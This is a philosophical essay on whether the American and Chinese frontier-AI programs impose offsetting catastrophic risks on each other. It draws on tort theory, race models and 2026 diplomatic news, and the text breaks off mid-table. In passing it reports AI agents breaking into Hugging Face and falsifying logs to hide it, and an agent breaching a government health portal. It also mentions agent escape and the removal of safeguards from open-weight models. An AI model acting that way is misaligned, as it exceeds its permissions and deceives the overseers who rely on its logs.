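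The same model can look level with its rivals on one test and far behind on another. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its high rank in tests of front-end coding. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found it well behind at cyberattacks, which matter more for directed risk than a coding leaderboard does. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

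It is unclear how much extra danger a half-year lead brings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A country half a year behind will soon be using models as capable as the leader's are today, so the two countries may create nearly equal danger from use. The leader probably creates more of the danger from training, because it reaches each new level of capability before anyone has seen what such models do.

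Safeguards may shift the comparison the other way. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks in the institutes' tests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public versions have them on. The results therefore do not show how well the American safeguards would have worked.

Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of its release. Once a company publishes weights, it can't take them back or control who uses them, and users can try to train the safeguards away. The criminals who might benefit and their victims could live anywhere, so this is mostly a common risk. But open weights are not purely a Chinese practice. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as one that customers can use only through the company.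 Keeping software secret doesn't always contain it either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the American government.

Evidence is scarcest on military use. Stafford and colleagues describe how an AI adviser might wrongly warn of an imminent attack, or how a system that could locate a rival's nuclear weapons might tempt that rival to launch them first. Both scenarios are hypothetical and don't show what either military has deployed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming first strike against a nuclear power reliable. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders might still act on the fear of one. If Mueller is right, part of the directed risk depends on what each government believes about the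 other.

Overall, the United States has the more capable models and, judging by cyber tests, probably the greater capacity to attack. At least one leading Chinese company has released a very capable model with weak protection. These differences suggest opposite answers about which state imposes more risk on the other, and the evidence doesn't show which does or that the risks are equal.

### What nobody can measure

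The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to convert months of capability into a probability of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk from drivers because drivers crash often, but no AI catastrophe of the relevant size has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk.

Experts could judge the risk instead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers asking a council of experts how likely catastrophic harm would be if AI development went ahead without limits, but expects that states might reject the answer. They could disagree with the council about how much weight to give rogue AI compared with, say, mass unemployment, or be more or less cautious than it is. Comparing two rivals would be harder still, because each would want the other to be rated more dangerous.

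Governments may also misjudge each other's programs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that people making claims about China's progress often mistake ambitions for achievements. Public tests don't fully correct such errors, because they don't cover models that companies haven't released yet.

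Suppose the best available estimates, again invented, put the yearly risk from A's program between 1% and 10% and the risk from B's between 0.5% and 8%. A's risk could exceed B's by as much as 9.5 points, or B's could exceed A's by as much as 7, so the estimates cannot show which of them still has a complaint. C faces a combined risk somewhere between 1.5% and 17%, and its complaint covers all of it. The size of C's complaint is uncertain, but it runs against A and B as long as C's own contribution is close to zero.

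### How racing ties the risks together

The calculations so far treat each program's risk as a fixed number, but in a race, a state's caution can depend on what its rival does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. If safety work slows progress, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. Both states then choose less safety than would be best for them jointly.

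*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far safety falls when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

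Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety s. To win, the follower would have to set its own safety at least Δ lower, for an expected payoff of at most s − Δ. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

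The leader takes less care when its rival is closer in capability or more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when the teams know neither capability and 67% when they know both.

This makes it hard to say who imposes the risk. In the case with an 80% chance of disaster, the follower never wins, so all the risk comes from the leader's AI. Yet if the follower dropped out, the leader would have no reason to cut corners, and the risk would fall to zero. The follower keeps an 80-point complaint against the leader if one counts only the risk from each team's own AI. But if one counts all the risk that would vanish without a given team, each team accounts for the full 80 points and the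 complaints offset.

If we count all the risk that would vanish without a party, then when a man speeds only to beat his neighbor home, the neighbor would be responsible for the speeding, even if he drives carefully himself. Counting only the harm each party's own activity might cause fits Fletcher's cases better. But this simpler count would also excuse a state that deliberately provokes its rival into taking risks, so it probably needs an exception for provocation.

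*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of that knowledge. A firm that is behind therefore adds nothing directly to the risk until it takes the lead.

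Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that races while the other holds back can build a larger lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that when the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop only if its rivals do too. These models are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

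Gan tries to show how much racing could raise the risk of catastrophe. In the example, three labs compete to be first, and a catastrophe would destroy everything they all have at stake. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, this would take 69 months, leaving more time for safety research and lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the fall is only an illustration.

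In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states each choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind tends to give up, and one that has caught up has less need to gamble. The dangerous case is a capable state that is somewhat behind and very hostile to the leader, because cutting corners may be its only chance of winning. The shared risk falls if that state catches up, but when the two states are only moderately hostile, catching up raises the risk. So even an exact figure for the gap between the United States and China would not be enough to determine whether narrowing it made the world safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise contrasts a frontrunner that is far enough ahead to pause with a laggard that may be tempted to cut corners.

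None of these models can show that the American and Chinese risks are equal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players at the outset, and acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be involved in reality. The models also leave out states that stay out of the race, such as C. Adding C to any of them would give neither competitor a reason to go faster, since C can't overtake anyone. C would therefore contribute nothing to the risk, whether one counts only the risk from its own AI or all the risk that would disappear without C.

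## Whether the racing powers lose their complaints against each other

The American and Chinese programs may be about equally dangerous, though the evidence is inconclusive. The risks can offset each other only if they roughly match. Even if they do, it is an open question whether each government has lost its complaint about the danger from the other.

### The case for the offset

Each government chose to let its companies build frontier AI, and each now knows the dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: AI-aided cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, AI help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. This matters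 for the offset because a government can't accept a danger it doesn't know about.

Each side also expects to gain. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI, short for "superintelligence", is his administration's preferred term for AI. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters more than anything else, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao advises the government but does not speak for it.

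A government that objects to its rival's program while continuing its own is asking for more security than it grants. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. Beijing could reply that American systems have done damage too. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If Washington demanded that China stop building such systems while American companies continued, it would claim a protection for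 Americans that it denied to the Chinese.

This last point is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone having consented or benefited. To complain, a state has to appeal to a rule that the other state has broken. If Washington complains about Beijing, it could appeal to the rule that no state may expose another to a serious chance of catastrophe. That rule is plausible, but Washington breaks it too, and Beijing has no reason to accept a version that exempts the United States. The same goes for a Chinese complaint against the United States. So if each state puts the other at similar risk, neither government can fairly demand that only the other stop.

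### No wrong, or no standing to object

The conclusion that neither state wrongs the other is easily confused with the conclusion that each wrongs the other but neither is in a position to object. Both suggest that the two governments should stop accusing each other, but only the second implies that the accusations are true.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen drew this distinction in "Casting the First Stone" (2006). He started from a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain condemned Palestinian terrorism. Cohen left aside whether terrorism could ever be justified and asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn it. Someone accused of wrongdoing can deny the act, argue that it was not wrong, or discredit the accuser. Cohen was interested in the third response. The accused may say that the accuser has done something similar or worse, or is partly responsible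 for the act he condemns. Neither reply shows that the act was acceptable, and somebody else may still be free to condemn it.

Either power could use both replies. Beijing could point to the American program, or say that American pressure helped drive China into the race. Whether that pressure would also excuse China is a separate question.

Later philosophers have tried to explain why a hypocrite would lose the right to blame others. R. Jay Wallace, in "Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons" (2010), argues that a hypocrite treats his own interest in escaping blame as more important than other people's. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, in "Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame" (2018), hold that the right to blame rests on the moral equality of persons. Someone who is disposed to blame others but not himself for the same faults rejects that equality, and so forfeits the right.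 Patrick Todd, in "A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame" (2019), argues that the hypocrite lacks standing because he isn't committed to the values he invokes. On all three accounts, a critic should be able to regain his standing by admitting his own fault and starting to correct it.

Not everyone thinks hypocrites lose the standing to blame others. Macalester Bell argues in "The Standing to Blame: A Critique" (2013) that a hypocrite's blame can still be apt and do some good, for instance by making the other person see what he has done. This seems especially plausible for governments, since few have clean hands, and diplomacy would be nearly impossible if only those few could object to anything.

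The two conclusions have different consequences:

| | Neither state wrongs the other | Each wrongs the other but lacks standing |
|---|---|---|
| Does either owe the other a change of course? | No | Yes, both do |
| Can an outsider object on behalf of the people at risk? | No, because nobody is wronging them | Yes |
| What follows if one state stops? | The other begins to wrong it | The other was wronging it all along, and it can now say so |

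Suppose Brazil, which builds no frontier models, protests that the American program endangers the people of Shanghai. If matching risks mean that there is no wrong, Brazil is simply mistaken. If they take away only standing, Brazil's protest is in order, even though the Chinese government would look foolish making it. (What Brazil can say about the danger to Brazilians is a different complaint.)

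Fletcher's theory implies that the racing powers do not wrong each other, at least as far as compensation goes, because on his view a victim who imposed a matching risk never had a claim, even if both parties were careless.

Two careful drivers seem to have no complaint about the risk they impose on each other. Each gives up a little safety for a useful freedom, and it would be odd to say that they wrong each other whenever they pass. Two drunk drivers do seem to keep their complaints, because each had a duty to stay off the road and the other's drinking did not remove it. A police officer who stopped them both would not excuse them for being equally drunk. Each has lost, at most, the right to be indignant about the other.

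The fact that two states impose equal risks on each other probably shows that neither wrongs the other only if each was entitled to impose a risk of that size in the first place. If the risks are larger than that, their being equal can at most remove each state's standing to complain about the wrong. Whether the American and Chinese programs impose acceptable risks, as careful driving does, or unacceptable ones, as drunk driving does, therefore matters more than whether they are equally risky.

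### Two reckless programs

That is already a serious objection to the offset, which depends only on the difference between the two risks. As the invented figures showed, that difference is zero whether both risks are 20% or both are 2%.

For scale, about 40,000 people die on American roads each year out of roughly 340 million residents, so the average resident's yearly chance of dying there is about 0.012%. An AI program with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone would expose each person to more than 80 times that risk. The 1% is invented, but even a program with a 0.01% yearly chance would be nearly as dangerous to each person as the roads.

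Fletcher's main cases don't show that risks on this scale can cancel. He describes the activities that lead to strict liability (liability even without carelessness), such as blasting and crop dusting, as "reasonable and legally immune to injunction", meaning that a court would not order them to stop. He used reciprocity to decide who should bear the loss from activities that would continue anyway. With frontier AI, much of the disagreement is about whether the activity should continue.

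The best argument that the racing powers lose their complaints against each other is that people can accept grave risks from each other. Two climbers on one rope know that either might fall and drag the other off the mountain. If both agreed to the climb, neither wrongs the other by exposing them to that risk, and it is not an outsider's place to say that the summit wasn't worth it. Perhaps two governments that think AI is worth a large gamble can likewise take it together without wronging each other, however unwise it looks to everyone else.

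The reply works for climbers, who risk their own lives and could have stayed at home. It is weaker for duelists. English law treated a killing in a duel as murder, even though both men had accepted an equal and substantial chance of death. Many duelists also fought because they feared disgrace if they refused, which makes it less clear that they agreed freely. The reply depends more on real consent as the risk rises, so it cannot rest only on the risk being equal.

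### Joint reduction

Like the neighbors who store dynamite against a shared wall, two states can be equally secure and still lack the maximum security they are due under Fletcher's principle.

Suppose each program carries a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, and each state could cut its own to 2% by making sacrifices that both consider worthwhile. If both did so, the joint risk would fall from 19% to just under 4%. The two states are as secure as each other both before and after the cut, but their security comes close to the maximum only after it. It therefore seems that each state can still call on the other to reduce its risk, if it offers to do the same.

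The case for the offset does not rebut this demand. A state making the demand asks for no more security than it offers, and it can state a rule that applies to both sides. It is also not hypocritical, because it counts its own program as part of the problem. The superpowers made bargains of this kind over nuclear weapons. NATO objected to new Soviet medium-range missiles in the late 1970s and began deploying its own in 1983, but that did not make it absurd for the Americans to ask the Soviets to give theirs up. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap both sides' missiles.

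A reasonable reply is that "maximum" security cannot mean security whatever the sacrifice, since that standard would forbid driving. Governments may also disagree about how much to give up for security. China could object to a freeze on capabilities because it would preserve the American lead, and a pause that lasted until China caught up would have little appeal in Washington. Neither side can be expected to cut back first if it cannot check that the other will follow.

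I think these points narrow the demand without defeating it.

Each racing power still has a claim to reductions in risk that both sides can verify and that burden each of them less than the danger they remove. Some candidates already exist. GCSP notes that a Chinese standards framework and South Korea's AI law both use roughly 10²⁶ computing operations in training to identify the most advanced systems. In June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before its release, and Chinese standards also point toward testing before release. According to DonanımHaber, the Chinese experts in Hong Kong rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down but favored working with the United States on safety. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested borrowing safety standards and mandatory incident reports from civil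 aviation. Such measures would not stop the race, but either state could ask the other to adopt them without asking for special treatment.

### A waiver made from fear

The offset also assumes that each power has given up its complaint by choosing to compete. A pilot who dislikes the danger from other aircraft can stay on the ground, but a government may believe that staying out of the race would let its rival dominate it.

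Whether fear undoes a choice depends on where the fear comes from. A patient who agrees to surgery because he is afraid of dying has still agreed. But if a man signs a contract because the other party has threatened him, that party can't hold him to it. Likewise, if the United States builds AI mainly because it fears China's AI, it would be strange for China to treat the American program as permission to go on endangering Americans. The United States could not treat China's program that way either.

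Bessent's remark about the best defense suggests that fear is part of the American motive, but the United States also wants to stay ahead. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. These ambitions matter because a state that hopes to win has chosen the race more freely than one that only wants to avoid losing.

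One way to separate the motives is to ask what each government would do if its rival stopped. If it would stop too, its participation is weak evidence of what risks it accepts. If it would carry on for profit or power, its waiver of complaints against the rival looks more genuine. Each would probably slow down somewhat and carry on, in which case it has waived part of its complaint, but nobody can say how much.

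A defender of the offset can also drop the waiver and rely on equal security, which doesn't require anyone's consent. This is the better reply, but without consent the defender can no longer use the comparison with the climbers, which was the best answer to the objection about reckless programs.

### Citizens who chose nothing

Governments decide whether to race, but a catastrophe would kill people who had no say in the decision. The executives and engineers who build the systems, and the officials who approve them, are fairly similar to Fletcher's pilots. A schoolteacher in Ohio and a farmer in Sichuan are more like the family in the house. Their complaints cancel only if their governments' actions count as their own.

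Philosophers disagree about how far citizens share responsibility for what their state does. Anna Stilz, in "Collective Responsibility and the State" (2011), argues that citizens of a legitimate democratic state share responsibility for its acts even if they voted against them, because the state acts in their name when it secures their rights. They may therefore have to help repair the damage, though she does not claim that they are all to blame. Avia Pasternak, in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), argues that this liability depends on whether citizens willingly take part in their state, which many people under authoritarian governments do not. Holly Lawford-Smith is more skeptical, and argues in *Not in Their Name* (2019) that ordinary citizens are generally not culpable for what their states do.

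Even Stilz's view does not support the offset, because having to pay for the harm one's state has done is very different from losing protection against being killed. After a war of aggression, the aggressor's citizens may have to pay taxes toward reparations, but that doesn't mean the victim was free to bomb them in their homes. A theory that tied the loss of complaints to democratic participation would also perversely imply that Americans have a weaker complaint against Beijing than Chinese citizens have against Washington, simply because Americans can vote.

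A defender of the offset might answer that states could hardly deal with one another unless they could act for their people. Treaties bind citizens who dislike them, and governments sometimes give up their citizens' claims. In the 1981 Algiers Accords, which freed the Americans held hostage in Tehran, the United States agreed to bar the hostages' claims against Iran.

This shows that a government can waive its citizens' claims, at least in law. But the hostages had already suffered the harm, the agreement specified which claims the government was giving up, and the hostages were freed in return. Their case gives little support to the idea that the US government, by letting OpenAI train a model, has given China permission to endanger Americans. Some Americans have also objected openly. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced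 AI development and a ban on superintelligence. People who agree with her do not seem to have accepted the risks of the race.

The citizens' complaints therefore seem to survive, against the foreign government and perhaps against their own as well. It is less clear who should voice them. If two drunk drivers collide and one has his child in the back seat, the child has a full claim against the other driver, even though the father is badly placed to express outrage. Similarly, Beijing may be a poor advocate for the farmer in Sichuan, but its conduct does not weaken his case. He could press it himself, or another state could press it for him.

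### The complaints that survive

Even if the offset works for the risk that both powers share equally, several complaints between the two governments remain.

A state can object to any risk its rival imposes beyond what it imposes itself. Bessent's description of Chinese models as dangerous may be such a complaint, if he means that they have weaker safeguards than American ones. That would not be hypocritical, but he would have to show that the difference is real and that nothing on the American side outweighs it. He would also be entitled to ask China only to reduce its risk to the American level, not to stop.

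Two states with similar military AI may have no complaint about each other's capabilities, but each can still complain if the other uses those capabilities against it or threatens to. Boxers accept punches in the ring but not an ambush in the parking lot, and a boxer who has ambushed someone else still has a right not to be ambushed. According to VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes deliberate AI attacks from accidents or unexpected behavior during research. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face seems to belong with the accidents. A government that used AI to shut down a rival's hospitals could not justify the attack by pointing out that the rival's labs had accidents too.

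If one state breaks a promise to another, the other has a complaint regardless of how the risks compare. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons, as noted in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

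It would be hard to prove that either side had broken the newer promise. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese version is also vaguer. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi speaks of keeping AI "under human control" without mentioning the military. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A promise this loose supports only a complaint about a flagrant breach, and even that complaint would be weak if the state making it had broken the promise first.

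If each state can demand a joint reduction, it can also complain when the other will not discuss one. The American and Chinese governments have both done something to answer that complaint. China's Commerce Ministry announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York in September 2026, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. During Xi's state visit later that week, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gives November 27 as the date of the next meeting. The American government counts that meeting as the first dialogue, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* explains, while Beijing counts it as the second.

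The plans for that round were modest, and none would limit how fast either country develops AI. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary in 华尔街见闻, expressed hope for a shared definition of "major risk", rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

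The rivalry continued in the week of the Shenzhen summit, when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington may see the restrictions as a way to reduce the danger from China, but they don't reduce the danger that the United States poses to China. If the two risks match, they offset each other, and a one-sided demand of this kind fails.

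Neither government is in a strong position to accuse the other of refusing a mutual slowdown. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which comes close to refusing in advance. But Beijing would have a much stronger complaint if it had offered to slow its own program in return. Its public position that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI is not such an offer. For now, the incident channel is a better test of whether a racing government can still complain about its rival. Warning the other country that an AI agent has escaped requires little sacrifice and protects both countries, so a government that kept quiet about an escape could hardly defend itself by saying that its rival was racing too.

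## The excuse that a rival leaves no choice

"If we stop, they won't" is probably the most common defense of racing to build advanced AI. This defense combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that stopping would make nobody safer, because the rival would build the dangerous systems anyway. The second is that stopping would let the rival dominate the state that stopped. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make both points when they warn that a company that paused alone might fall far behind its competitors without making anyone safer, and they think the same is true of countries.

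### The cab driver and the gunman

In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a New York case from 1941, a taxi driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman. The cab rolled on and injured a mother and her two small children, who sued the taxi company and lost. Fletcher considers the jump an unreasonable risk, because a crowd of pedestrians was nearby. But he thinks the driver was excused because he acted under compulsion, and we can't fairly ask a man to stay in a car with a gun pointed at him.

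The excuse concerns the driver rather than the act of jumping. It gives nobody a right to abandon a moving car, and in Fletcher's theory the family still has a right to recover, though they can't enforce it against this driver. A justification such as self-defense would remove that right, because an attacker has no claim against someone who had a right to use reasonable force. Whether an act is justified depends on its harms and benefits and on who was the aggressor, while whether it is excused depends on how much choice the actor had.

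An excuse is less useful before any harm has happened. Fletcher describes a man who honked his horn in dense fog to warn a tug that seemed headed for the shore. The tug's captain expected a signal to guide him into port, so he steered toward the noise and ran aground. Fletcher excuses the man because he couldn't have known about the signal, but adds that anyone who could have stopped the honking in time would have wanted to. Similarly, fear of a rival might make a government less blameworthy for a dangerous AI program, but other states could still be right to ask it to stop.

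Fletcher allows the excuse even when a frightened person chooses badly, so a government that misjudged its rival might still be excused. He does not allow it for someone who created the emergency.

### Whether stopping would make a difference

If two programs each carry a separate risk, stopping one lowers the total risk. The claim that stopping makes no difference is more plausible if the danger comes with a certain level of capability that the rival will soon reach anyway. Even then, stopping would delay the danger and leave more time to prepare for it.

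The rival's progress may also depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the output of American models, copy methods others have already tested, and buy training data after it gets cheaper. The article estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. American companies are trying to stop the copying, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data others harvest from its models by 90–99%. If that lasts, an American slowdown would slow China less, but China would also be further behind to begin with.

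Suppose, though, that the rival really would cause the same catastrophe. Courts have considered similar arguments about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railroad may have merged with other fires before it reached a man's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railroad could be liable if its fire was a material element in the damage, even if the other fires would have done the same damage. Otherwise, if two people each started a fire big enough to destroy a property, each could blame the other's fire, and the owner would have a claim against neither.

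The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a starker case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made him worse off, since the other's shot would have killed him anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On this view, two states that each run a program dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe can both be in the wrong.

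A defender of racing could answer that these cases concern harm already done, whereas a government has to decide in advance, and a large sacrifice that saves nobody seems to have little point. This is a good reply to a demand that one state stop alone, but not to a demand that both states reduce the danger together.

The defender might also say that stopping would make things worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic man will take the job. A government might similarly say that someone is going to build powerful AI and that it would do so more carefully than its rival. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that builders can change how large the risks are, and he rejects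 the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

If he is right, a careful state has a reason to keep building, but it can't also say that what it does makes no difference. The argument also doesn't help a state that drops its safeguards to keep up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set a good example also induces others to race. This objection doesn't apply to George, because his taking the job doesn't make anyone else build weapons faster.

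### The fear of domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a state's security depends on who controls it, and another state is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a government that holds back might permanently lose its independence.

Amodei (2026) makes perhaps the strongest version of this case, because he also takes the dangers of racing seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it might leave it to authoritarian powers. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly while democracies protect their lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants that lead to be "as large as possible" and calls for withholding advanced chips from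 China, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorized copying of American models.

The lead matters to this plan because a state that is far ahead can use some of its lead for testing. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help them engage with Chinese experts on safety. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the steps Amodei proposes. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely.

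Critics question how a lead would turn into domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, and why model quality should matter more than factories, energy or alliances. He also asks why anyone expects the United States to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that authoritarianism describes how a country is governed internally and doesn't show that the country threatens others.

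Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more specific reasons for doubt. A state might need a large lead to dominate its rival, and such a lead would be hard to keep. Companies can't reliably stop a determined government from stealing their models, and a state that feared subjugation might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centers. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead might grow, but so would the chance that nobody stayed in control.

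These objections are reasons to think domination is less likely, but they don't rule it out. If a small chance of human extinction is worth worrying about, a small chance of permanent domination probably is too. Bauschard himself agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

China can use the same excuse. According to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. If Beijing believes that, an American lead "as large as possible" gives China a reason to develop AI faster.

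### When pausing is in a state's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the possible outcomes as each state might see them. On the usual view, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing scores higher whatever the rival does. They lower the score for racing together to 1 because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because it is doubtful that the winner would dominate. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

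But a state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races. These payoffs support the excuse if the rival really won't stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain its rival wouldn't stop. They argue that no state is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, examines when pausing would be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is the advantage of winning. When W is 1, the winner takes everything.

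If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chances. Let p be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, let s be the safety level when racing (0.85), and let B be (1 − s)/σ. The state then does better to pause in these cases:

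- If its rival pauses: C ≥ W(1 − p)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1
- If its rival races: C ≥ sW(1 − p)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

If two states are evenly matched, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each should pause when the other does as long as C is at least 1.6. This means the drop from losing to catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times the drop from winning to losing. A state should pause while its rival races only if C is at least 8.9. Between these values, it is stable for both states to race and also for both to pause.

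The preprint identifies four "worlds" with different stable outcomes, and the plea that the rival leaves no choice fares differently in each:

| World | What the states do | Does the rival leave no choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | No, pausing is in each state's interest |
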